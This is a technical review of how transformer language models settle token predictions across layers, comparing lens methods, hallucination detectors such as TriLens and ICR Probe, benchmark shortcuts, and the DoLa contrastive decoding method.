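For the first step, Geva and colleagues read the 50 most probable tokens from the subject's state and measured what share of them appeared in a list of likely attributes drawn from Wikipedia. The share rose with depth to nearly 50%. In GPT-2 XL, cancelling the early feed-forward updates reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. For "Iron Man", the tokens at layer 40 of 48 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

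The evidence for extraction comes from reading each attention update at the last position through the output matrix. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention update from at least one layer had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. The answer's average rank in the subject's state was only about 1,000 at the moment of extraction. When the researchers replaced the subject's state with its version from an early layer, extraction became up to 50% less frequent, so the earlier enrichment matters.

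This account explains how a model can process a fact early and still predict it late. The logit lens at the last position cannot show "Apple" until attention has moved the information there. In GPT-2 XL, the attention heads whose weights encoded links between subjects and attributes were mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. That corresponds to layers 16 to 30 of a 32-layer model, which roughly matches the upper layers in the CoNLL-2003 table. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it makes the late arrival of names plausible.

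The account does not show that only facts arrive late. Geva and colleagues studied only factual prompts, so they did not measure how other words that depend on distant context reach the last position. Their vocabulary readings also have the logit lens's weakness at early layers, but blocking attention tests the model directly. Tracing gives limited evidence of where facts are stored, because it shows which states matter in one run and usually restores a block of neighbouring layers at once. According to Geva and colleagues, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that changing weights elsewhere in the network can also change a fact. For settling times, though, where a fact is stored matters less than the layer at which the answer reaches the end of the prompt.

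### Names against other content words

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, come closest to the comparison that the hypothesis needs. They used the tuned lens on four models and recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual token became the most probable one. For ordinary text, they had each model continue passages from English Wikipedia, with 100,000 passages for each part of speech. For facts, they used questions from the MQuAKE dataset that the model answered correctly. These are their approximate averages for two 32-layer models:

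| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Adjective, verb or noun | close to 20 | close to 20 |
| Answer that is a single token | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

Predictions of facts clearly settle later than predictions of determiners. But the prediction of a single-token fact settles no later than that of an ordinary adjective, verb or noun, and in Pythia-6.9B it settles somewhat earlier. Only the first token of a longer answer settles later than these words. Late settling is therefore weak evidence that the next token comes from a stored fact, though it is good evidence that the token is not a determiner.

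The comparison is imperfect because the facts come from questions and the content words from encyclopaedia text. The fact experiment also leaves out wrong answers, while the part-of-speech experiment includes whatever the model predicted. Correct answers may be easier to predict on average, which would make facts appear to settle earlier than they would if wrong answers were included.

Some predictions settle late even though they need no stored fact about the world. When Gupta and colleagues asked models to label a text as positive or negative, both labels reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, but the choice between them came later. In Pythia-6.9B, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. To test this division without a lens, the researchers took the state from a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice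 question. Pythia-6.9B still produced one of the letters A to D when the state came from an early layer, but produced "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later one. The choice between sentiment labels therefore happens in the upper layers, as does the choice between names.

### Rare words and common words

Frequency alone could produce part of the difference, because function words are among the most frequent tokens in any text and most names are rare. Gupta and colleagues sorted the vocabulary by token frequency in Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Around 80% of those first-layer predictions changed by the end. First-layer predictions outside the thousand most frequent tokens almost always changed.

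Gupta and colleagues interpret the frequent tokens predicted in early layers as statistical guesses. With almost no information about the context, a model does best by predicting common words, and it replaces them as more information arrives. Such a guess will often be right when the next word is "the", but almost never when it is "Soyinka". The prediction of "the" can therefore appear to settle at layer 1, before the model has used the context.

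Lucky guesses especially distort a measure of when a token first reaches the top rank, because the token may later lose that rank. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time the eventual token crossed each rank threshold. Function words still came earlier than content words, so lucky early guesses do not explain the whole difference. At layer 10, the top token matched the final prediction almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words.

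Whether names settle later than other words of the same frequency remains untested. A fair comparison would pair a name such as "Soyinka" with an equally rare verb, in contexts where the model gives both about the same final probability. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Chuang and colleagues made such pairs. Their results are consistent with a delay specific to names, but also with all rare words settling later.

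### The first token of a name

Tokenisation also affects when predictions settle. A common name may be one token, while "Soyinka" needs several. After the first piece, the next is often easy to predict from spelling or from a familiar phrase. Gupta and colleagues found that in three-token answers, the first token became Pythia-6.9B's top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. If "New York City" followed this pattern, "New" would become the top prediction late and "City" well before the middle of the network.

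All three tokens are part of a name, so a label such as "entity" puts late and early predictions in the same group. This may explain some of the entity tokens in CoNLL-2003 for which the embedding layer was farthest. It also means long names will give a different average from short ones, even if the model needs the same knowledge for both. Geva and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating the next token as the attribute, even when it is only a piece such as "Wash" for "Washington". Their account of extraction therefore applies to the first token of an answer and doesn't explain how the model completes the rest.

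Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a longer name needs more depth than a single-token answer because the model has to anticipate the tokens that follow. Rarity could also explain the difference, since tokenisers tend to give frequent words their own token and split rare ones. The researchers also looked at incorrect answers, using Gemini 2.5 to identify which wrong continuations were attempts at a fact and where each attempt ended. In these, the second token of a two-token answer still appeared at an earlier layer than the first, but multi-token answers no longer needed more layers on average than single-token ones.

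They suggest that recalling a wrong fact may take less effort. The models may also have tended to give well-known names when they were wrong, such as New York for the capital of the United States. The wrong names would then be more frequent than the right ones, which could explain why the extra delay disappeared.

### What early readings can show

A poor lens could also make predictions appear to settle late. Both heat maps and the CoNLL-2003 check rely on the logit lens. Gupta and colleagues compared it with the tuned lens and found that the two gave nearly opposite results for the early layers. At these layers, most of the logit lens's top tokens were not among the thousand most frequent, and it gave frequent tokens far too little probability. The readings got closer to the final distribution at deeper layers.

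This makes the lower rows of the heat maps unreliable but has less effect on the upper rows, where Chuang and colleagues saw the difference between names and function words. The CoNLL-2003 table is affected more because much of it depends on layer 0, where the state is the embedding of the current token, before attention has added any context. If the lens also gives common words too little probability, layer 0 will be especially far from a final distribution that favours "the" or "of". Part of the 75.6% may therefore reflect the lens rather than early settling.

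In some models, a prediction read from layer 0 is misleading. MPT-7B uses the same weights for its word embeddings and its output matrix, so applying the output matrix directly to the embeddings comes close to returning the input token. Chuang and colleagues excluded layer 0 for that model.

The tuned lens also shows function words settling before facts, so the logit lens's faults cannot be the only cause of the pattern. But the tuned lens may have its own bias towards frequent tokens. When a hidden state contains little information, the prediction that best matches the final distribution is an average over many contexts, in which common words dominate. Gupta and colleagues tested for a related bias by cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000 and retraining the lens. In early layers, "the" remained the second most frequent top prediction.

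That result makes it unlikely that mere repetition during training produced the effect. It does not show that the model itself is predicting "the", because the lens could still default to common words when a state contains little information. Gupta and colleagues object that this fault would appear at every layer, since they train each layer's translator in the same way. But later states contain more information, so the lens would rely less on word frequency there.

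### Changes in confidence near the end

A late change in the distribution can also be a change in confidence, with the top token staying the same. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) deleted and swapped whole layers and proposed four stages of processing. In the first, the model combines neighbouring tokens into coherent words and names. In the second, it builds up features of the context but makes little progress towards predicting the next token. In the third, it turns those features into predictions. The last stage, "residual sharpening", removes features that are no longer useful and would add noise to the prediction. In that stage, more neurons suppress tokens than promote them. If this is right, the upper layers adjust every prediction, whether or not it depends on a fact.

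Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identified one way in which this happens. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, have large weights but hardly affect the scores of particular tokens. GPT-2 Small has a state of 768 numbers, and its output matrix almost ignores about a dozen directions in that space. Entropy neurons write mainly in those directions. They make the state larger without favouring any token, and the final normalisation then divides everything by a larger number, so that all the logits shrink together. If the logits shrink by a factor $c$, a distribution $p$ becomes

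$$p'(v)=\frac{p(v)^c}{\sum_w p(w)^c}.$$

The candidates stay in the same order, but their probabilities move closer together when $c$ is below 1. Llama-2-7B, the model in Wu and colleagues' heat map, has such neurons too. Stolfo and colleagues fixed each last-layer neuron at its average activation over 4,000 tokens. For one group of neurons, this changed the entropy of the output but rarely its top token.

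Suppose that only "1986" and "1987" are possible, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and that the last layer halves the logits. The probabilities become 0.81 and 0.19. Entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.48 nats, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is only 0.024. Changes in confidence can therefore alter layer entropy considerably while explaining little of a very high divergence. They better explain small differences, such as those that can decide which layer is farthest.

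Individual candidates are more vulnerable to changes in confidence. In the example, the probability of "1987" almost quadruples in one layer, although that layer adds no information about the year. If the probabilities were constant over the three layers before, the cross-layer entropy over all four layers is 1.18 nats for "1987" and 1.38 for "1986". "1987" is the less likely year, but it looks more "factual" because the model's confidence fell. This happens only if the set of layers includes the one where confidence changes, but it shows that a sharp rise need not come from recall.

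Entropy neurons can be active even where the model only has to copy earlier text. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. The model's predictions became very confident on the repeated text, and one entropy neuron counteracted this. When the researchers held that neuron at its average activation from the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Entropy can thus change substantially in the last layer for tokens that are already in the prompt.

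A second group, which Stolfo and colleagues call token frequency neurons, could affect names more directly. These neurons move the output towards or away from the general frequency of each token. The paper examines one in Pythia 410M that makes rare tokens more likely and common ones less likely when its activation increases. This brings the output closer to the real frequencies, because the model tends to predict common words too often. Since most names are rare, such a neuron could make them more likely in the last layer without any recall of facts about the subject. Stolfo and colleagues report token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, all much smaller than the models in the heat maps. If similar neurons caused the late rise of names in LLaMA, other rare words should rise in the same layer.

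## Does the pattern across layers separate true answers from false ones?

Classifiers trained on readings from every layer often separate correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 in the best reported results. It is less clear that they detect truth, because in some widely used datasets the wrong answers are also longer or worded differently. When the true and false versions differ by a single fact, the model's final probability has so far separated them better than the detectors it was compared with.

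### The same fact in different wordings

Jiang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-chat's right and wrong answers about the same fact. They took the facts from COUNTERFACT, a collection of subjects, relations and objects, and wrote roughly four templates for each relation, which gave them more than 30,000 prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right object appeared in its first ten tokens. Because each comparison uses the same fact, the difficulty of the fact cannot explain the difference, though the wording of the question can.

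They used the logit lens to check how often the correct token ranked first before the output. Averaged over relations, the correct token at its best layer ranked first in 77.6% of the cases where the model answered correctly and 31.3% of those where it answered wrongly. In most failures, then, the middle layers did not rank the correct token first either. Methods that use those layers have most to gain from the remaining three in ten, where the correct token ranked first but was later overtaken. But the wrong tokens that the model produced also ranked first in 68.0% of cases at their best layer, so a token's ranking first at an earlier layer is weak evidence that it is correct.

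Jiang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell correct answers from wrong ones, using the probability of the model's chosen token at each layer. The classifier doesn't need the right answer as an input. The table gives its accuracy.

| Model | Logit lens curve | Tuned lens curve | Both curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 83.9% | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84.9% | 84.0% | 87.8% |
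| OPT-6.7B | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.4% | 76.4% | 82.2% |

The comparison has no column for the final probability alone, so it does not show how much the earlier layers contributed. The researchers also shuffled all the curves before setting a fifth aside for testing, so the same fact or template could occur in both training and test data. Because many of the errors were not wrong names, a classifier could do well on them by recognising replies that begin with "not", without distinguishing a true name from a false one. On multiple-choice questions, where all the options are answers of the same kind, Kim and colleagues found that correct and incorrect choices rose at the same layers.

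### When middle layers are more accurate

A model's predictions can also be more accurate at a middle layer than at the last one. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) produced this effect with false demonstrations, which are worked examples with wrong labels placed in the prompt before the real question. They tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. In the main condition, they swapped the labels consistently, for example by marking every positive example "negative". They used the logit lens to read the model's preferred label at each layer.

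Accuracy followed a similar course through the early layers whether the demonstrations were true or false. The two curves separated at a depth the researchers call the critical layer, which in GPT-J was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept improving with true demonstrations and fell with false ones. The next table shows average accuracy for three models, with and without their later layers. The standard errors are about 1.5 points.

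| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers removed | True labels, full model | True labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Only GPT-J shows a large gain from removing the late layers. Halawi and colleagues traced the harm from these layers to their attention heads. Removing only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as removing whole layers, while removing only the late feed-forward networks left it at 38.0%. Some of the late heads attended to the labels of similar examples earlier in the prompt and copied them. Removing five such heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false demonstrations across the datasets.

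In this setting the change in the upper layers makes the prediction worse, and a decoding method that favours whatever those layers add would favour the copied error. However, the experiment tested text classification with false information in the prompt, not recall from memory. When Jiang and colleagues looked at failures of recall, they found that mainly the late feed-forward networks lowered the probability of the correct token and raised that of the wrong one. A late change can therefore make a prediction worse for different reasons, and you can't tell from its size alone which reason applies or whether the prediction got worse at all.

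### ICR Probe and TriLens

More recent detectors combine a measurement from every layer. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure whether attention or the feed-forward network is the main source of each layer's update. For a given token, they calculate how strongly the update points towards the state of each token in the context, and convert the results into a distribution over those tokens. They then compare this distribution with the layer's attention scores, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A low value means that the update follows attention, and a high value suggests that the feed-forward network has added something else. Averaging over tokens gives one number per layer, and a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters turns these numbers into a judgement of the whole answer.

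TriLens, Yang and colleagues' detector from June 2026, uses layer entropy instead:

1. The model processes a question together with an answer supplied by the dataset.
2. At every layer, the detector takes three vectors: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream.
3. It applies the logit lens to each vector and computes the entropy of each resulting distribution.
4. It joins the entropies into one list, with 84 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B, 96 for Llama-3-8B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B.
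5. A small neural network, trained on answers labelled correct or hallucinated, converts the list into a score.

The model does not predict from an attention or feed-forward output alone, so Yang and colleagues interpret those readings as showing which tokens a single update promotes. They expect the updates to promote the same tokens when an answer is correct. When the dataset supplies a wrong answer, the feed-forward network may still promote the right token, which would spread the probability over more candidates and raise the entropy.

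They tested three models on four question-answering datasets. HaluEval, SQuAD2 and HotpotQA include a passage for the model to draw on, while their version of TriviaQA makes it rely on memory. They used 10,000 examples from each dataset, half correct and half hallucinated, with four-fifths for training. The table compares the AUROC of TriLens with those of ICR Probe and SAPLMA, a classifier Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023 that works directly on hidden states.

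| Model | Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD2 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | SAPLMA | 0.812 | 0.741 | 0.833 | 0.777 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ICR Probe | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriLens | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAPLMA | 0.773 | 0.702 | 0.769 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ICR Probe | 0.808 | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriLens | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.810 |
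| Llama-3-8B | SAPLMA | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.777 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3-8B | ICR Probe | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriLens | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.886 |

TriLens beats ICR Probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.121 AUROC, and has the highest score in 11. SAPLMA scores highest in the other, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ICR Probe came first in 10 of 12 combinations, and SAPLMA beat it in the other two, both on TriviaQA. The advantage of these layer-by-layer measurements is therefore least reliable on TriviaQA, the dataset that depends most on stored facts.

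The size of the gain is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues say they ran ICR Probe themselves, yet all four of its scores for Gemma-2-9B match those published by Zhang and colleagues to four decimal places. Yang and colleagues report one of these scores for SQuAD2, but Zhang and colleagues report it for the original SQuAD. If Yang and colleagues reused the published scores, the two detectors were not tested on the same examples in that part of the comparison.

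### How much the earlier layers add

Entropy in the residual stream accounts for much of TriLens's performance. When a linear classifier replaces the neural network, the residual entropies alone reach an average AUROC of 0.814, and adding the attention and feed-forward entropies raises it to 0.878. Supplying three copies of the residual entropies, to match the length of the full list, leaves the AUROC at 0.814, so the attention and feed-forward entropies contain information that the residual ones lack. The linear results are safer to rely on here because the neural network's average for the same features is 0.909 in the main results but 0.869 in the experiment that varies where the entropies are measured.

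TriLens outperformed a classifier trained on layer divergences, but it used three numbers per layer while the divergence classifier used one. A fairer comparison uses only the residual entropies, and Yang and colleagues report those results for their other experiments. The figures below are AUROCs for Llama-3-8B. Its TriLens scores in these experiments almost exactly match those in the divergence comparison.

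| Dataset | Divergence, all layers | Residual entropy, all layers | All three entropies | Residual entropy, best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.762 | 0.871 | 0.914 | 0.727 (11th of 32) |
| SQuAD2 | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.754 (12th) |
| HotpotQA | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.943 | 0.864 (32nd) |
| TriviaQA | 0.868 | 0.854 | 0.886 | 0.834 (32nd) |

When each measure supplies one number per layer, entropy still does better on the three datasets with passages, but divergence does slightly better on TriviaQA. With a linear classifier, both score 0.838 on TriviaQA. So entropy's advantage over divergence does not extend to questions answered from memory, at least in this model. Adding the divergences to the full set of entropies changed the average score by less than 0.001, which suggests that a classifier can get much the same information from either measure.

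The last column matters more for decoding. On TriviaQA, the best single layer is the final one, where the reading is the model's output distribution. Its entropy alone gives an AUROC of 0.834. Adding the other 31 layers raises this to 0.854, and then adding the attention and feed-forward readings raises it to 0.886. Most of the separation therefore comes from the model's uncertainty at the final layer. The earlier layers help more in Qwen2.5-7B, where the final layer's entropy scores 0.720 on TriviaQA and the complete detector scores 0.810.

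The most informative layer varies by dataset. For Gemma-2-9B, it was the second on HaluEval, the third on SQuAD2 and the second to last on the other two datasets. A difference visible after two or three layers probably reflects the words in the answer, because the model has done little processing by then and the logit lens is unreliable at that depth. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that ICR Probe's score on the same model fell most on three datasets when they left out the middle third of the layers, and on HaluEval when they left out the last third.

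TriLens also transfers fairly well. When Yang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, the average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.738 for ICR Probe and 0.678 for SAPLMA. This makes it unlikely that the classifier learned only features specific to one dataset. It could still rely on features the datasets share, since all four have short answers and equal numbers of correct and hallucinated examples.

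### Judging a finished answer

TriLens evaluates answers that the model did not write. The model is fed each token of the supplied answer, including tokens it would never have chosen, so high entropy may be a response to strange text. This is useful for checking an answer, but it is different from warning that the model is about to make its own mistake. *Grounding Probes* (2026) illustrates the difference by detecting hallucinations from the hidden states of a second model, which only reads the text, so the signal need not reflect how the error arose.

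TriLens learns from labels, so its success also does not show that low entropy means truth. A signal can even reverse direction between datasets. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested a detector based on how much a model's internal states vary across ten sampled answers. The detector scored 0.82 on one dataset but 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far worse than guessing, because the model repeated popular myths with little variation.

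During decoding, a system must choose between candidate tokens before the answer is written, and layer entropies cannot rank those candidates. To compare "1986" with "1987" using TriLens, the system would have to append each candidate, run the model again and score the result. TriLens was trained and tested on complete answers, so its scores may not be accurate after a single token.

Zhang and colleagues used ICR Probe to give individual tokens in three example answers a probability of being correct. In two wrong answers, "hectares" received 0.04 and "Vietnam" 0.19, while "The" received 0.98. In the correct answer, the name "Cree" received only 0.55, and a blank token 0.06. They conclude that the method works on individual tokens only when those tokens are crucial to the answer. The examples don't show whether the probe detects false names or gives names in general lower scores than common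 words.

### What the wording gives away

A detector can score well without detecting truth if the dataset's true and false answers differ in some simpler way, such as length. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tested a rule that always picks the shorter of two answers. The rule was right 88.8% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.9% on HaluEval, where guessing gives 50%. HaluEval's correct answers come from people and its wrong ones from a language model, so they also differ in style. On HaluEval, a classifier that only counted the words in each answer reached an AUROC of 0.966, higher than any TriLens score there.

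It is unclear how much this affects TriLens. Yang and colleagues compared it with six methods, none of which uses only the answer's length or words. They built their own TriviaQA examples, in which the length difference may be smaller, but they used the HaluEval labels as supplied. If wording played a part, one would expect an early-layer signal like the one in Gemma-2-9B.

TruthfulQA has a milder version of the problem. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that uses six properties of an answer's text, including length, hedging and the number of negations. With no access to a model's internal states, it reached an AUROC of 0.715, which fell to 0.641 without the count of negations. True answers to questions about popular misconceptions often deny something, so a detector may learn to score denials as more likely to be true. For comparison, SAPLMA averaged 0.706 on TruthfulQA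 over the 12 models that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined answers that models wrote themselves and found that incorrect ones also tended to be longer, so the difference in length is not always an artefact of how a dataset was built. Length alone often matched or beat more elaborate detectors. A detector that uses length may therefore be useful in practice, but its success does not show whether the layers contain knowledge of the truth.

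Hussain and Kantarcioglu made the broadest attempt to remove such shortcuts, with 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets. Their own detector, DRIFT, is a classifier trained on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. With Llama-3.3-70B, it scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the dataset's questions. A text comparison with no access to the model scored 0.98 on the supplied answers. However, it compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, which a detector in use would not have, so the word-counting classifier is better evidence of the same problem.

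Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as a set of freely written answers. DRIFT scored 0.915 on it and SAPLMA 0.911. Their text comparison scored 0.77, so even this dataset may contain clues in the wording. On RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents and people mark the errors, Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results table includes one score of 0.78 and another of 0.39.

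Other work suggests that internal-state detectors can work on RAGTruth. *Grounding Probes* reports a score of 0.894 for its probe, or 0.859 when each type of task counts equally. The higher figure is partly due to differences in how often each model and task produces hallucinations, which a detector can exploit, but even the lower figure is well above chance. *Mycelium* (2026) explains such conflicting results by noting that a score depends on the detector, the dataset, the labelling rule and the unit of text being judged. An AUROC of 0.9 on supplied short answers and one of 0.5 on long answers about documents can therefore both be accurate.

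### Hidden states and changes between them

Hidden-state probes are an obvious alternative to entropy across layers, because they use the model's full vectors, with thousands of numbers, and can work from a single layer. If the way a prediction develops matters, measurements of change between layers should work better than the states themselves. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested this by giving a classifier the upper-layer states instead of the differences between them. Averaged over 12 models, the states scored 0.718 on TruthfulQA and the differences scored 0.669. On HaluBench, the scores were almost equal, at 0.883 and 0.879. The useful information seems to have been in the states, and calculating the differences added nothing.

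*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports that a detector based on changes between layers outperforms a single-layer probe on unfamiliar questions. The probe chose the right answer more often on the dataset used for training (68.6% to 62.2%), but the change-based detector did better on average over eight sets of reasoning questions (64.7% to 59.5%). This may be because much of the information about the answer's wording stays the same from layer to layer and cancels out when one layer's state is subtracted from another's. The paper's own detector, which adds back some information about the states, reaches 73.1%.

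Other studies found little transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained linear probes on several tasks and found that the directions separating right answers from wrong ones were mostly unrelated between tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) moved detectors between RAGTruth and SQuAD and got near-random results from both simple probes and more elaborate methods. TriLens's score of 0.848 is much better, but no one has tested TriLens on the same transfer. A probe that works only on questions like its training examples may have learned only what errors look like in that dataset.

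### Changing a single fact

In FACTOR, each false passage differs from the true one by a small factual edit, which removes most of the clues in length and style. The shortest-answer rule scores between 1% and 5% on FACTOR's three parts, below the 25% expected from guessing. VitaminC has similar controls but tests whether a claim agrees with supplied evidence. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* compares several detectors on both datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often each detector gave the correct option the highest score. The first three columns are averages over detectors trained on three sets of reasoning questions, and the last uses the model's average log-probability per token, with no training.

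| Test | Single-layer probe | Change between layers | Change and state combined | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 29.9% | 39.4% | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| FACTOR, news | 31.2% | 44.9% | 58.2% | 72.3% |
| FACTOR, expert | 55.5% | 50.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| VitaminC | 62.3% | 57.6% | 67.1% | 65.1% |

The model's own probability scores highest on all three parts of FACTOR. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that log-probability was close to useless for detecting hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth, but detection is a different task. A detector must compare answers to different questions, and a correct answer to a hard question can have a lower probability than a wrong answer to an easy one. FACTOR compares options for the same passage, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison. Decoding also compares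 candidates in the same context, so the final probability is a stronger baseline there than the detection results suggest.

The detectors in the table were at a disadvantage because their training examples contained no factual passages of this type. Training on the right material helped unevenly. Linear probes were fitted to each factual test and scored on held-out examples. The best layer reached 52.6% on FACTOR's Wikipedia part and 61.5% on its news part, both still below the model's own probability. It reached 97.9% on the expert part, but from only about 47 examples. On VitaminC the probe reached 89.0%, far above the 65.1% from probability. In these tests, the middle layers offered the clearest extra information when the model had evidence to check a claim against, with less sign of it when the model had to tell a true passage from an altered one without such evidence.

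## How does decoding by contrasting layers use the disagreement?

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), a method by Chuang and colleagues, compares candidate tokens by how much their probability has grown since an earlier layer, whereas ordinary decoding uses only their final probability. It needs no extra training or outside documents. It is based on an older method that compares two models.

### Contrasting two models

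*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) aims to improve long, open-ended text. Searching for the most probable text makes a model repeat itself, while sampling lets it drift off topic. The method runs a large "expert" model, such as OPT with 13 billion parameters, alongside a small "amateur" from the same family with 125 million. Small models make both mistakes more often, so each token's score is its log-probability under the expert minus its log-probability under the amateur. In one example, the expert favoured repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the subtraction gave "1961" a strong advantage.

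That work measured fluency and coherence, not truth. Chuang and colleagues applied the same subtraction to facts, with an earlier layer of the same model serving as the amateur. They reasoned that lower layers supply grammar and common associations and that higher layers add knowledge. They illustrate this with a question about the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer because it is a plausible kind of answer, while the correct "Olympia" gains probability only in the higher layers. Subtracting an earlier layer therefore favours "Olympia".

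### The algorithm

DoLa repeats the same steps for each new token:

1. Run the model once and read the final distribution, along with the distribution at each candidate layer. The candidate layers are the even-numbered ones in a chosen range, which for LLaMA-7B is either layers 0 to 14 or layers 16 to 30.
2. Compute the layer divergence of each candidate layer and select the layer with the largest, $m$.
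3. Discard every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token by the log ratio of its final probability to its probability at layer $m$.
5. Apply softmax to the scores, then pick a token greedily or by sampling.

In symbols, a token that passes the filter gets the score

$$s(v)=\ln\frac{p_L(v)}{p_m(v)},$$

and all others get minus infinity. Softmax undoes the logarithm, so each new probability is proportional to the ratio itself:

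$$\hat p(v)=\frac{p_L(v)/p_m(v)}{\sum_{w}p_L(w)/p_m(w)}.$$

The sum runs over the tokens that passed the filter. For long answers, DoLa also penalises tokens the model has already used, because Chuang and colleagues found that the contrast sometimes made the model repeat whole sentences.

In the cross-layer entropy example, suppose that candidates A, B and C are the only tokens to pass the filter and that the fourth layer is the final one. The ratio's effect then depends on which earlier layer DoLa selects.

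| Candidate | Final probability | Ratio to the first layer | DoLa probability | Ratio to the third layer | DoLa probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.2% | 1.05 | 13% |
| B | 0.35 | 350 | 49.9% | 3.5 | 43% |
| C | 0.175 | 350 | 49.9% | 3.5 | 43% |

Ordinary greedy decoding would choose A. DoLa nearly rules A out when it uses the first layer, because A was already probable there. It also gives B and C the same score, although B's final probability is twice C's. A fourth candidate that rose from 0.0001 to 0.05 would have a ratio of 500 and score higher than both, although its final probability is only an eighth of A's. Unlike cross-layer entropy, the log ratio depends on the direction of change, so a candidate whose probability falls gets a negative score. But the ratio doesn't distinguish correct tokens that rise late from wrong ones, and in Jiang and colleagues' logit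 lens readings, the wrong tokens were the ones that appeared in the last two layers.

DoLa's contrast can help only when the earlier layer's distribution is neither uniform nor identical to the final layer's. If the earlier layer gives every token the same probability, dividing by it leaves the final layer's ranking unchanged. Li and colleagues note the same about a uniform amateur. If the two layers are identical, every ratio is 1 and all the tokens that passed the filter tie.

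### The plausibility filter

Li and colleagues introduced the filter, with the same threshold of 0.1, to prevent two kinds of error. One is the false positive, in which an absurd token gets a high score. In the "1961" example, the expert model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, and the amateur model gave it about 8 in 100 trillion. Both probabilities were tiny, but the log of their ratio was 10.6, the highest of any token. Tiny probabilities also fluctuate between the layers of a single model, so DoLa needs the same filter.

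A false negative is an obvious token with a low score. For example, the word "unicorn" consists of two tokens, and once the first has appeared, both models give the second a probability of nearly 0.99. The log ratio is then only 0.0006, lower than for many bad continuations. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter solves this by removing every other token when the top token has more than 10/11 of the probability, about 91%.

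The same rule prevents DoLa from correcting confident errors. If the model gives the wrong year, "1987", a probability of 0.95, the filter removes every alternative, however strongly the layers disagree. DoLa can change an answer only when the final layer gives another token enough probability to pass the filter.

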